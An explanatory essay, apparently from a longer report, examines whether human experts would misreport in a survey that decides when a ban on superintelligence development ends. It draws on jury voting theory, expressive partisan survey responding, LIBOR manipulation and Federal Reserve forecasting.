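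The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the analyst knows the respondents. If he thought only twenty experts always said "dangerous", he would estimate 57 percent instead of 50. The organisers of a survey on superintelligence would have to estimate how many experts on each side had stopped reporting their evidence, and both sides would dispute the figure.

One of Morgan and Stocken's results favours a lifting condition that binds the government. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, Morgan and Stocken found that when only two policies are possible, voters in a referendum always convey some information, but respondents to a poll may be unable to convey any that the policymaker can believe. A survey whose result automatically ends or prolongs the ban is more like a referendum, because no official interprets the answers afterwards.

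### Why a shared goal is not enough

Even experts with the same goal can have a reason to misreport, as the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applied the idea to juries. A vote affects the outcome only when it is pivotal, so a juror who cares only about reaching the right verdict should ask what the evidence would look like if her vote were pivotal, and the answer may outweigh what she has seen herself.

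Suppose ten experts must say whether superintelligence is safe, and the ban ends only if all ten say "safe". Before anyone looks at the evidence, safe and dangerous are equally likely. Each expert then receives an independent signal that is right 80 percent of the time. Everyone wants the ban to end if the risk is below 5 percent, and to stay otherwise.

An expert whose signal is "dangerous" would, on that evidence alone, put the chance of danger at 80 percent. But her answer matters only if the nine others all say "safe", since otherwise the ban stays whatever she says. If they answer sincerely, all nine have "safe" signals. Each such signal multiplies the odds of safety by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and her own signal divides them by 4. The odds of safety in the only case where her answer counts are therefore

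4⁹ / 4 = 4⁸ = 65,536 to 1.

That is a risk of about 0.0015 percent, far below her 5 percent limit, so she also says "safe". She does this even though her own evidence indicates danger and she does not want to deceive anyone.

If all her colleagues reasoned the same way, everyone would say "safe" regardless of their signals. She would then learn nothing from the nine other answers, and she should go back to reporting danger. In the stable outcome with these numbers, experts with a "safe" signal always say "safe", and experts with a "dangerous" signal say "safe" about 44 percent of the time.

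The table compares this outcome with sincere answers and with a rule that requires only seven of the ten to say "safe".

| Rule and behaviour | Chance that the ban ends if superintelligence is dangerous | Chance that the ban ends if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree, sincere answers | 0.00001% | 11% |
| All ten must agree, strategic answers | 0.25% | 30% |
| Seven of ten must agree, sincere answers | 0.09% | 88% |

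When experts answer strategically, unanimity, which legislators would probably choose out of caution, is almost three times as likely as the seven-of-ten rule to release a dangerous technology. It also keeps the ban on a safe technology far more often. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same problem in juries, where requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. Larger juries can make wrongful convictions more frequent, and adding experts would have a similar effect. With 100 experts instead of ten, the chance of wrongly ending the ban under unanimity rises from 0.25 to 0.31 percent, while the chance of rightly ending it falls from 30 to 24 percent.

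Under the seven-of-ten rule, nobody has a reason to misreport. An expert with a "dangerous" signal is pivotal when six others say "safe" and three say "dangerous". With her own signal added, the odds of safety are 16 to 1. That is a 5.9 percent risk, which is above her limit, so she wants the ban to stay and says "dangerous". Sincere answers make sense when the rule sets the required agreement close to the level that would justify lifting the ban.

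Unanimity would suit extremely cautious experts. With these signals, an expert answers sincerely under a unanimity rule if the highest risk she accepts is between about one in a million and one in 65,537. Someone who weighs human extinction against a few more years of waiting might well set her limit in that range. The problem arises when a law requires near-total agreement from experts who would personally accept a much larger risk.

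### Would experts reason this way?

The figure of 65,536 to 1 holds only if the experts' signals are independent. AI researchers read the same papers and rely on the same companies' test results, so they can all be wrong together. If her nine colleagues based their answers on a single source, their agreement would count as one signal, and the odds of safety after her own "dangerous" signal would be even. If they had three independent sources, the odds would be 16 to 1, and she would still report danger. She would have a reason to say "safe" only if they had four or more.

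Shared evidence thus makes sincere answers more likely, but it also makes agreement less informative. *When Consensus Acquits* extends this point to a court that someone may have captured. An honest court with overwhelming evidence and a captured court both produce unanimous verdicts, so unanimity can be the least trustworthy result. A few dissenting votes suggest that the judges were free to disagree. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rule was to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. A unanimous "safe" from a panel with close ties to AI companies would be suspect for the same reason.

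The argument also assumes that experts answer once and don't talk to one another beforehand. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds discussion among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium with either addition. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. In an expert survey, a researcher with worrying evidence can likewise publish it beforehand so that her colleagues take it into account, and the organisers can repeat a survey that fails to reach consensus. An expert who expects another survey next year has less reason to worry that her lone answer of "dangerous" will permanently block a safe technology.

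It is also not obvious that people think about what a pivotal answer implies. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, using laboratory groups of three or six people. Each participant received private evidence about which of two states was true, then cast a vote equivalent to conviction or acquittal. The researchers varied whether conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote and whether the group could deliberate first. When conviction required unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

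The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), a working paper on the experiment, reports that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted. A model in which people respond to incentives but make mistakes could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts. Mistakes matter more under unanimity because a single stray vote for acquittal prevents a conviction. Similarly, under a lifting condition, a few experts who answered carelessly, or who refused on principle to call a dangerous signal safe, would keep the ban in force and undo much of the damage from strategic answers.

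*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* suggests that people find the reasoning difficult. In paired experiments, participants voted either one after another or all at once. Those who voted in turn learned from earlier votes, but when everyone voted at once, the information implied by being pivotal "does not seem to be reliably processed". An expert survey would normally collect its answers all at once. But its respondents would be better at probability than most people, and a campaign could explain the argument to them in a paragraph, so it would be unwise to count on them missing it.

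Even an expert who follows the argument may not find it worth acting on. In the ten-person example, an expert with a "dangerous" signal has only a 2.7 percent chance of being pivotal if the others answer sincerely. In all other cases, a false "safe" changes only the public record, where her name may appear beside a claim she doesn't believe.

### Answering to look competent

Experts also care about what their answers suggest about their ability. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) tests a model of this motive that Visser developed with Otto Swank. In the model, two experts decide whether to go ahead with a risky project. An able expert's signal is always right, a less able expert's signal is no better than a coin toss, and neither expert knows which kind they are. If their signals conflict, at least one of them must be less able, and the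 project isn't worth the risk.

Outsiders see the decision but not the signals, so they can only infer from a go-ahead that the two experts' signals agreed. If half of all experts are able, a go-ahead raises the estimated chance that a given member is able from 50 to 60 percent, and a rejection lowers it to 45 percent. Members who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes approve a project despite conflicting signals. A panel on superintelligence could face similar pressure to announce a clear verdict, because a split would suggest that some of its members didn't understand the subject.

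In the experiment, half the participants formed two-person committees and the other half judged the members' ability. The judges thought more highly of committees that approved projects. But when signals conflicted, committees whose pay depended on these judgements approved projects no more often than committees whose pay didn't. Committee members responded to the chance of a higher payoff, but less than the theory predicted.

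Members could also tell the judges how confident they were. About half made statements that depended at least partly on their signals, although in theory such statements are worthless because everyone would claim to be confident. The judges gave higher ratings to members who expressed more confidence. An expert in a published survey could conclude that a firm answer earns more respect than an honest "I don't know". Reputation may also matter more outside the laboratory, because experts there have spent decades building theirs. Renes and Visser cite another experiment, by Fehrler and Hughes, in which open proceedings stifled the exchange of information within committees and made members unwilling to change their minds.

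### Exaggerating to make the average more accurate

An expert may even exaggerate because she wants the published result to be accurate. When many people have seen the same evidence and one person knows something more, a simple average gives the shared evidence too much weight. To correct this, *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) proposes paying experts for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own answers, which would lead them to exaggerate by shifting their answers towards what only they know.

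Suppose the ban ends if the mean estimate of a panel of ten is below 5 percent. Nine members have read the public evidence and put the risk at 4 percent. The tenth has read it too, but has also seen an unpublished safety test, and she puts the risk at 6 percent. Since she knows everything the others know and more, 6 percent is the best estimate the group could make. If she answers sincerely, the mean is 4.2 percent and the ban ends. To bring the mean up to 6, she has to write

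10 × 6 − 9 × 4 = 24 percent.

Her answer is four times what she believes, yet it makes the published figure correct and keeps a ban that the full evidence supports. The organisers couldn't tell it from an attempt to prolong the ban regardless of the evidence. If they discarded it as an outlier or used the median, the result would be 4 percent and would leave out the evidence that only she had.

To exaggerate this way, she has to know what the others will say and what they have seen. If two members of the panel had seen the same test and each wrote 24 without consulting the other, the mean would be 8 percent instead of 6, which they would have reached by each writing 14. Peker's theory avoids such errors by assuming that everyone knows how the evidence is distributed, and even then it allows infinitely many equilibria.

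Peker tested the idea by asking 321 students living in the United States to predict the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each student saw two sets of ten sample flips, one shared and one private. In the main conditions, each student was grouped with computer players that relied only on the shared flips, and earned a bonus for the accuracy of the group's average. A control group earned the bonus for individual accuracy.

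Participants whose bonus depended on the group's accuracy shifted their predictions towards their private evidence more than the control group did, by 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty. The differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. Most participants who exaggerated did so by less than the best amount, which in the larger groups often meant predicting an end of the scale.

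The problem was unusually easy to see under these conditions because participants knew exactly how the other members would answer. An AI expert who exaggerated with the same good intention would have to guess how much her colleagues already knew, and could easily overestimate how much of her evidence was new to them. Even if every member meant well, the panel could publish a figure that none of them believed.

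## When do respondents answer to make a statement rather than report a belief?

Experts who exaggerate to change a decision must think their answers count, but experts may answer expressively even if they don't think so. Taking a stand for one's own side can be satisfying, a survey takes only a few minutes, and nobody penalises a false answer. Political scientists have studied expressive answers for two decades, mostly by asking Americans about facts that make one party or the other look good.

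### What a statement costs in honesty

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, describe the choice with a simple model. A respondent picks one of two answers, and one of them flatters her side. She likes to be honest, so each answer is worth as much to her as the probability that it is true. The flattering answer also gives her a bonus, *c*, for the pleasure of supporting her side. If she thinks the flattering answer has a probability *p* of being true, she gives it whenever

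*c* ≥ 1 − 2*p*.

The less certain respondents are, the less honesty they give up by answering to make a statement. Suppose a survey asks whether superintelligence can be developed safely, and one respondent belongs to a circle that has warned against it for years. Suppose also that we measure the honesty of an answer by the probability she gives it. If she is 95 percent sure that superintelligence can be developed safely, answering "not safe" lowers her honesty from 0.95 to 0.05, so she will do it only if siding with her circle is worth at least 0.9 to her. If she is 55 percent sure, a benefit of 0.1 is enough.

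Paying for correct answers discourages respondents from answering to make a statement. If a respondent values the payment for a correct answer as much as she values honesty, the bonuses she needs from supporting her side double, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1.8 and 0.2. But payment has no effect on someone who is completely unsure. She is equally likely to earn it with either answer, so she may as well support her side.

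People seem to enjoy answering political questions. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, describe an experiment in which respondents could skip to the end of a survey or answer five extra questions first. Overall, 64 percent chose the extra questions, and almost 80 percent did when they expected questions about partisan disputes or rumours. As Malka and Adelman note, curiosity could also explain the choice, and people can enjoy giving an answer they believe.

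### Misreporting and biased recall

Respondents sometimes believe the one-sided answers they give. Few people know the unemployment rate, so when a survey asks for it, they work it out from whatever comes to mind. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the rate and infers that it must be high because Republicans control the White House. If she cared more about being accurate, she might distrust that shortcut and think further. Political scientists call this shortcut congenial inference, and many count both it and deliberate misreporting as expressive responding.

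In a survey on superintelligence, the difference between a biased answer and an expressive one matters because they need different remedies. A researcher who has just read about an alarming safety test may forget a dozen reassuring ones and put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent. Her answer is biased but sincere, because she believes that figure. A colleague may believe the risk is 5 percent but write 15 to show his alarm. The organisers could in principle learn his real estimate. More time and a balanced summary of the evidence might make her answer more accurate, but would not stop him from overstating his.

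Prior and colleagues add that people may knowingly give a false answer for strategic reasons, such as to influence public opinion. A poll on the economy can't separate this motive from loyalty, because both favour the same answer.

### Paying for correct answers

If Democrats and Republicans disagree less when they are rewarded for correct answers, some of their disagreement probably wasn't a firm difference of belief. Bullock and colleagues tested this in a 2008 online survey of 419 partisans. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question about subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under President Bush. For half of them, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers also asked for obscure facts, such as the date of Bangladesh's independence, and found little sign that people were looking up answers.

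On the questions that divided the parties, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 11.8 percent of the response scale without the prize draw and by 5.3 percent with it. A correct answer was worth an estimated 17 cents, so more than half of the gap may have come from people who valued giving a partisan answer at less than that.

Their second experiment, with 795 partisans in 2012, examined respondents who don't know the truth. One group received between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. Another group had the same offer but could also answer "don't know" for between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer. The gap between the parties' answers was 14.5 percent of the scale in the control group, 5.8 percent when only correct answers were paid, and 2.8 percent when "don't know" was paid too. Almost half of the answers in the last group were "don't know". Respondents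 who chose it gave up a chance at a larger payment and a chance to support their party, which suggests that many partisan answers that look firm come from people who know they are guessing.

Prior and colleagues found a similar effect in nationally representative surveys of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Respondents answered five questions about economic conditions, and some earned one or two dollars for each correct answer. The researchers measured bias as the share of errors that made the respondent's party look good minus the share that made it look bad. Payment cut this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

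In the 2008 survey, some respondents got no money but read a short appeal, partly in red type, saying that accurate answers were important to the research. The appeal reduced bias about as much as paying two dollars per answer. Bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal.

Both methods worked about half as well when the questions mentioned President Bush, although the difference could be due to chance. A survey that decides whether a ban ends could hardly avoid political cues, since every respondent would know what a high or low answer meant politically.

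### Answers that nobody could believe

Paying respondents can make them think harder as well as report more honestly, so researchers who want to isolate deliberate misreporting need a question whose answer everyone can see. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, used the dispute over the size of Donald Trump's inauguration crowd. They showed people photographs of that crowd and of Barack Obama's visibly larger one, and asked which had more people. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

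Carelessness would explain a few wrong answers in every group, but not a 13-point difference between the two sides. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports a replication in which more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph. After mail-in voting became a partisan issue in 2020, a sizeable proportion of Florida Republicans whose voting records showed that they usually voted by mail told a survey that they usually voted in person.

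These cases show that some people knowingly misreport, but the questions made misreporting unusually tempting. Even so, about 85 percent of Trump voters did not choose the wrong photograph, though it was an obvious chance to defend their candidate.

Other tests have found almost no misreporting. The political scientist Adam Berinsky studied two rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that members of the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. Malka and Adelman report that he tried several ways of encouraging honest answers without paying respondents, and none changed how many people endorsed the rumours. He concluded that expressive answers were rare, though the encouragement may have been too weak.

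Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who confidently believed the 2020 election was stolen kept that view over time, which is unusual for a political misperception. They conclude that expressive responding is not "an all-or-nothing proposition", since there is good evidence for it on some questions and none on others.

### How large the effect usually is

Combined data from 44 American studies, with about 71,000 respondents, give the best estimate of the average size of expressive responding. Under ordinary survey conditions, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by about 19 percent of the response scale. When researchers used payments, appeals or other methods to discourage expressive answers, the difference fell by a quarter, to about 14 percent.

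Paying respondents for correct answers reduced bias by about a third. Appeals and honesty pledges had a much smaller effect, about 2 percent of the scale. List experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones, found no expressive responding.

On average, about three quarters of the partisan gap remained, although the payments in the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues removed most of it. The true expressive share could be larger than a quarter, because a small payment or a polite request won't stop everyone from answering expressively. It could also be smaller, if payment changes answers for other reasons. Either way, the parties disagree less than the gap suggests. Their average answers rose and fell together from one question to the next, with a correlation of 0.81 before any treatment and 0.86 after it.

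An effect of this size could still decide whether a ban ends. In the example with 100 experts, 60 believe the risk is 2 percent and 40 believe it is 8 percent, a difference of 6 points. If a quarter of the reported difference were expressive, the reported difference would be 8 points. If the cautious experts produced all of the increase by writing 10, the mean would be 5.2 percent and the ban would stay. If each side moved by one point instead, to 1 and 9, the mean would be 4.2 percent and the ban would end. The outcome depends on whether one side is more inclined to make statements than the other, which the average for American partisans doesn't show.

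### Do smaller gaps prove that people were insincere?

Malka and Adelman think political scientists have read too much into the payment experiments. They accept that some partisans say things they don't believe, but argue that payment can narrow the gap between partisans' answers for other reasons.

Respondents paid for correct answers may give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. Someone who distrusts official unemployment figures could repeat the official figure for a dollar and remain unconvinced. Paying for "don't know" can make answers less partisan even when the original answers were sincere. An unsure person who trusts her party may offer its view as her honest best guess, then switch to "don't know" when that pays.

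Evidence is also mixed on whether paying respondents makes their answers more accurate. In surveys by Prior and colleagues, payment raised the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points. Malka and Adelman note that in experiments by Bullock and colleagues, payment made answers less partisan but not more accurate.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap*, offer another explanation, motivated guessing. Respondents who don't know the answer guess in their party's favour, so they are not hiding a better one. Commercial surveys often word knowledge questions in ways that encourage guesses. When the researchers removed this wording, partisan gaps were roughly 40 percent smaller.

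Paying respondents for correct answers has also narrowed partisan gaps less on bitterly disputed subjects. In one experiment that Malka and Adelman review, most of the gaps on matters such as climate change and illegal voting were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. In another, gaps of up to 50 points over COVID-19 didn't shrink at all, whether a correct answer earned 25 cents or a dollar. The risk from superintelligence is probably more like these subjects than like the level of government debt.

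Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, conclude that divergent answers often don't come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to say what does cause them.

Finally, Malka and Adelman argue that insincere answers can still be informative, because people who defend their party in a survey will probably also defend it in the voting booth. The first experiment by Bullock and colleagues is consistent with this. Among unpaid respondents, a typical difference in how pro-Democratic their factual answers were was associated with a 22-point difference in their likelihood of supporting Obama. Among paid respondents, it was associated with only a 13-point difference. Unpaid answers may therefore be better for predicting an election. But a condition for lifting the ban is meant to measure how dangerous experts think superintelligence is, and for that purpose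 an answer that reveals their allegiance instead is an error, even if they would act on it.

### When one answer hardly counts

Theories of expressive voting explain why people may care more about making a statement when they have less influence. A vote's practical value is the importance of the outcome multiplied by the chance that the vote decides it. In a large election that chance is tiny, but voters get the satisfaction of supporting a cause whether or not their side wins. So they may vote for something they would not choose if the decision were theirs alone.

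Suppose 101 experts answer "safe" or "not safe" in a survey, and the ban on developing superintelligence ends if a majority say "safe". One of them believes development is safe and wants the ban lifted, but her closest colleagues have campaigned to keep it. She cares a thousand times as much about the decision as about showing loyalty to them. She will therefore answer "not safe" out of loyalty only if the chance that her answer decides the result is below one in a thousand.

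| Chance that each of the other 100 experts says "safe" | Her chance of being pivotal | What determines her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | The decision |
| 60% | 1% | The decision |
| 70% | about 1 in 77,000 | Loyalty |

These figures assume that she knows how the other respondents lean. If she is unsure, the survey might be close, so her chance of changing the result is higher than in the last row. She may also overestimate her influence, as most students in Puppe and Rollmann's donation experiment did.

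Experts who answer out of loyalty can change the result of a survey even if none of them wants to, because each may assume that the result isn't close and that one answer won't matter. If seventy of a hundred experts believe that development is safe but twenty of them say otherwise out of loyalty, only fifty will say it is safe, which is one short of a majority.

For most experts, the answer that shows loyalty probably also favors the decision they want. Someone who wants to keep the ban and register alarm has two reasons to give a high number. The expressive reason applies even when the result looks certain, while the strategic reason applies only when it looks close. Close results are also the ones that a small distortion can reverse.

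The aggregation rule affects how quickly the strategic motive weakens as the sincere result moves away from the threshold. Experts can hope to move a mean across the threshold even when the sincere result is some distance away, but an expert on the losing side of a lopsided survey has almost no influence on a median, so only the expressive motive is left.

According to Malka and Adelman, Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews tested how people answer political questions when each person has less influence over the result. They paid all participants for correct answers. Some earned the money if their own answer was right, while others voted in groups and earned it only if a majority was right. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was about 5 percentage points when people decided alone and about 13 when they voted. Voters were also 12 points less likely to give a correct answer that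 was unwelcome to their party. The questions and the reward were the same in both conditions, so the most likely explanation is that voters risked less money by giving a partisan answer.

### How much carries over to AI experts

These studies tested members of the public, mostly on questions whose answers the researchers could look up. A survey on superintelligence would ask specialists about future events that may never happen, or may happen only when it is too late to learn from the answer.

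A few studies have asked about the future, with inconsistent results. In the preliminary paper *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed Americans about inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election. Paying respondents for accuracy reduced the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' expectations by about 70 percent. In a separate test of forecasts after Trump took office, Republicans were more optimistic about the economy than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with a $2 incentive. That reduction could be due to chance. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* quotes Graham, who ran the test, calling the gap "mostly genuine".

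Malka and Adelman describe a third study, from April 2020, in which paying respondents did not reduce partisan differences in forecasts of COVID-19 cases but greatly reduced them in forecasts of Trump's approval rating. People clearly give expressive answers to forecasting questions as well as to questions about known facts, but nobody can yet say which forecasting questions prompt them.

All of these forecasts resolved soon enough for the researchers to pay the winners. Estimates of catastrophe from superintelligence don't resolve that soon, so an organiser couldn't compare paid and unpaid experts to measure how much of their disagreement is expressive. The photograph method fails too, because it needs an answer that no informed person could believe, and AI researchers have publicly defended estimates across most of the scale.

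The line between a statement and a belief also becomes less clear. An expert may feel that any figure between 2 and 20 percent is defensible and choose 20 to sound a warning, without concealing a number she thinks is more accurate. In the model of Bullock and colleagues, respondents who are this uncertain give up little by answering to make a statement. That is a reason to expect more such answers from AI experts than from people asked about the unemployment rate, although fewer of those answers would count as lies.

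Expertise may not protect against the problem. In Prior and colleagues' surveys, bias was greatest among the people who knew most about politics. Payment and appeals reduced it in that group but made no difference to people who knew little. Malka and Adelman report that in the photograph study, the gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 9 points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one. Knowledgeable people are better at recognising which answer helps their side. But the combined data from 44 studies show no greater effect among educated respondents and little sign of one among strong partisans, so it would be wrong to assume that specialists are worse than everyone else. Specialists also have professional norms of accuracy and may have thought about the question for years, which should leave less room for hasty inference.

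The estimate of a quarter comes from American party politics, and there is no good reason to apply it to AI researchers. They are not divided into two established parties, and many may feel no loyalty to either side of the debate about a ban. The finding most likely to apply to them is that some people misreport what they know only for the satisfaction of the answer, and that a payment of a few cents can be enough to stop some of them.

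Appeals for accuracy are the only remedy in these experiments that an organiser could use unchanged, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. In Prior and colleagues' survey, an appeal worked as well as a two-dollar payment, but a similar appeal had no significant effect when Bullock and colleagues tried it, and the average effect across studies is small. An appeal would cost the organisers almost nothing, but an expert who wants to send a warning might see a request to take the question seriously as another reason to write a high number.

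## What have professionals done when their reported estimates affected money or policy?

The people in the experiments on expressive answers stood to gain a dollar or two. Bankers, central bankers, economic forecasters and medical advisers have given estimates with much more at stake, and courts and researchers have examined some of them. Some of these professionals clearly shaded their answers, but there is also evidence that consequences can make people more truthful.

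### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an interest rate calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Each day, every bank on a panel stated "the rate at which an individual contributor panel bank could borrow funds" from other banks just before 11 a.m. A bank didn't have to borrow anything, so its answer was a judgement. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time, investigated how Barclays had answered. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) explains that, for US dollars, the organisers took submissions from 16 banks, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the other eight.

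Lenders and traders around the world used LIBOR to calculate payments on mortgages, business loans and interest-rate derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on future interest rates. In the first half of 2011, privately negotiated interest-rate derivatives had a total nominal value of $554 trillion. LIBOR and its euro counterpart, EURIBOR, were by far the most common reference rates for those in dollars, euros and sterling.

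A single bank could move LIBOR even with an answer that the formula threw out. Suppose the 16 banks' honest answers run from 5.00 to 5.15 percent in steps of 0.01. LIBOR, the average of the middle eight, is then 5.075 percent. If the bank whose honest answer is 5.07 answers 4.90 instead, the organisers drop its answer, but the answer of 5.03 moves into the middle eight and LIBOR falls to 5.07 percent. On three-month contracts worth $10 billion, that drop of 0.005 percentage points is worth $125,000.

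Barclays' derivatives traders knew each day how much they would gain or lose if the rate moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The FSA found that between January 2005 and July 2008, Barclays took requests from traders, including some at other banks, into account on numerous occasions when making its submissions. Mortgage Solutions (2012) reported that the FSA identified at least 173 requests concerning US dollar LIBOR. Barclays also tried to influence what other banks submitted, mostly for EURIBOR.

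From September 2007 to May 2009, Barclays also wanted its submissions to make it look financially sound. During the financial crisis, commentators treated a high submission as a sign that a bank was struggling to borrow, and the press asked whether Barclays' figures indicated a problem. Its managers believed that other banks were submitting rates that were too low, and they told their own staff to submit lower ones. Barclays' figures still remained high compared with those of other banks. If its managers were right, a bank that answered honestly would have looked weaker than it was.

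The organisers published each bank's submissions daily. This openness didn't prevent the shading, and it gave Barclays its second motive. The regulator, the FSA, noticed little at the time. When it later audited its own handling, it reviewed 97,000 documents in detail and found 26 that referred to "lowballing" (deliberately low submissions) or could have been read that way.

The FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling early, and Mortgage Solutions put the accompanying American penalties at £230 million. The FSA concluded that the bank's conduct had created a risk of manipulated rates. That finding does not establish how far the published rates were wrong, if at all.

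Criminal courts found it harder to decide what counted as a false answer. In 2015 a jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former trader at the Swiss bank UBS, of conspiracy to defraud, and he served five and a half years in prison, according to the CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions* (2025). Hayes admitted asking for submissions that would help his trades, but said he asked only for figures within the range that a submitter could honestly defend. The trial judge told the jury that a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be honest.

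The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) that this was a mistake. The rate was a matter of opinion, often a choice from a range of legitimate figures, so a submission was false only if it didn't represent the submitter's actual opinion, and it was for the jury to decide whether it did. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, but added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

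A law against false answers in an expert survey would face the same difficulty. A researcher who wants to keep the ban might report the highest probability of catastrophe she considers defensible, and that answer might not be false. A prosecutor would have to prove that the figure was not her opinion, and a probability of catastrophe leaves much more room for opinion than a bank's borrowing cost.

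Regulators eventually stopped asking banks for their judgement. LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025) notes that LIBOR had gone out of use by 2024. Its main replacements are based on actual transactions. The American one, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, measures what borrowers paid for overnight loans backed by US government debt. The organisers of a superintelligence survey couldn't make the same change, because there are no transactions from which to calculate the risk.

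### Central bankers' forecasts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. The governors of the Federal Reserve and the head of its New York branch always have a vote, while the presidents of the other eleven regional branches take turns voting. Presidents without a vote still take part in the discussion and submit forecasts. A president who wants higher interest rates can argue for them by submitting a high inflation forecast.

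In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) examined individual members' forecasts and found that non-voters who favoured higher interest rates systematically predicted more inflation than the consensus, while those who favoured lower rates predicted less. He interprets this as an attempt by non-voters to influence the deliberations. A related study he wrote with Jan-Christoph Rülke found that non-voters' inflation forecasts also tended to be more dispersed than voters'.

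However, a member can sincerely expect high inflation and favour high interest rates for the same reason. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan examined all FOMC members since 1951 in *The Making of Hawks and Doves* and found that the inflation members had lived through strongly influenced their views on policy. A member who remembers high inflation may therefore believe a forecast that looks slanted. Tillmann's companion paper mentions another innocent explanation, that the Federal Reserve may consider it worse to predict too little inflation than too much. But that would push all forecasts upwards and wouldn't explain why members who favour low rates predict less inflation.

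The comparison between voters and non-voters is therefore the strongest part of Tillmann's argument. Its weakness is that governors always vote, so the non-voters are all regional presidents, and the two kinds of official forecast differently anyway. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, found that from 1992 to 2004 governors predicted lower inflation and higher unemployment than presidents did. They also found a regional bias in presidents' forecasts, which was larger for presidents without a vote and in the year before their own re-election. The larger bias among non-voting presidents supports Tillmann, because it comes from comparing presidents with other presidents.

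A later paper, *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017), found no sign of exaggeration among members who did vote. It matched their forecasts from 1992 to 2005 with their votes on interest rates. Members who had voted for higher rates than the majority predicted more inflation and less unemployment. Those who wanted rates a quarter of a point above the majority's choice typically predicted inflation for the current year at least a quarter of a point above the most common forecast.

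He sees an honest explanation for this. A member who believes the economy needs higher interest rates, but is outvoted, should expect more inflation than her colleagues do, because she thinks they have just set rates too low.

To check for exaggeration, Schultefrankenfeld compared members' forecasts from February and July of the same year. He expected members who wanted to emphasise a new position to revise their forecasts strongly. But among members who had switched between dissent and the majority, a one-point increase in the interest rate they favoured went with almost no revision to their inflation forecast. Among those who had not switched, it went with an upward revision of 0.18 points. He suggests that the members who switched may have wanted to avoid further attention.

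This doesn't refute Tillmann, since members who can vote have less need to use a forecast as an argument. The test also provides little evidence about persistent dissenters, who might have the most reason to exaggerate, because only two of the 124 pairs of forecasts came from members who dissented both times. But the two results together suggest that experts may be more inclined to slant their estimates when these are their only influence on a decision. Researchers whose only say over a superintelligence ban is through a survey would be in that position.

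### Forecasters who want to stand out

Economists in banks and consultancies also publish forecasts. Most of these forecasts have no prospect of changing policy, but the economists compete for clients and reputation, and being right gets a forecaster more attention when everyone else is wrong. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tested whether this competition affects answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters give the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia their predictions every quarter.

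Earlier research had found that individual forecasters overreact to news. When they raise a forecast, for example, the outcome tends to fall short of the new figure. Many economists took this as a psychological error. Gemmi and Valchev's idea is to distinguish error from strategy by looking at which news forecasters overreact to. Someone who simply overreacts should overreact to all kinds of news, whereas someone who wants to stand out should give too much weight to what only she knows and too little to what everyone knows.

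In their model, a forecaster wants her forecast to be close to the outcome but far from the average forecast. She chooses her forecast to maximise

−(forecast − outcome)² + λ × (forecast − average forecast)²,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much she wants to stand out. If λ is 0, she reports what she believes. Otherwise her best forecast is

expected average + (her belief − expected average) / (1 − λ).

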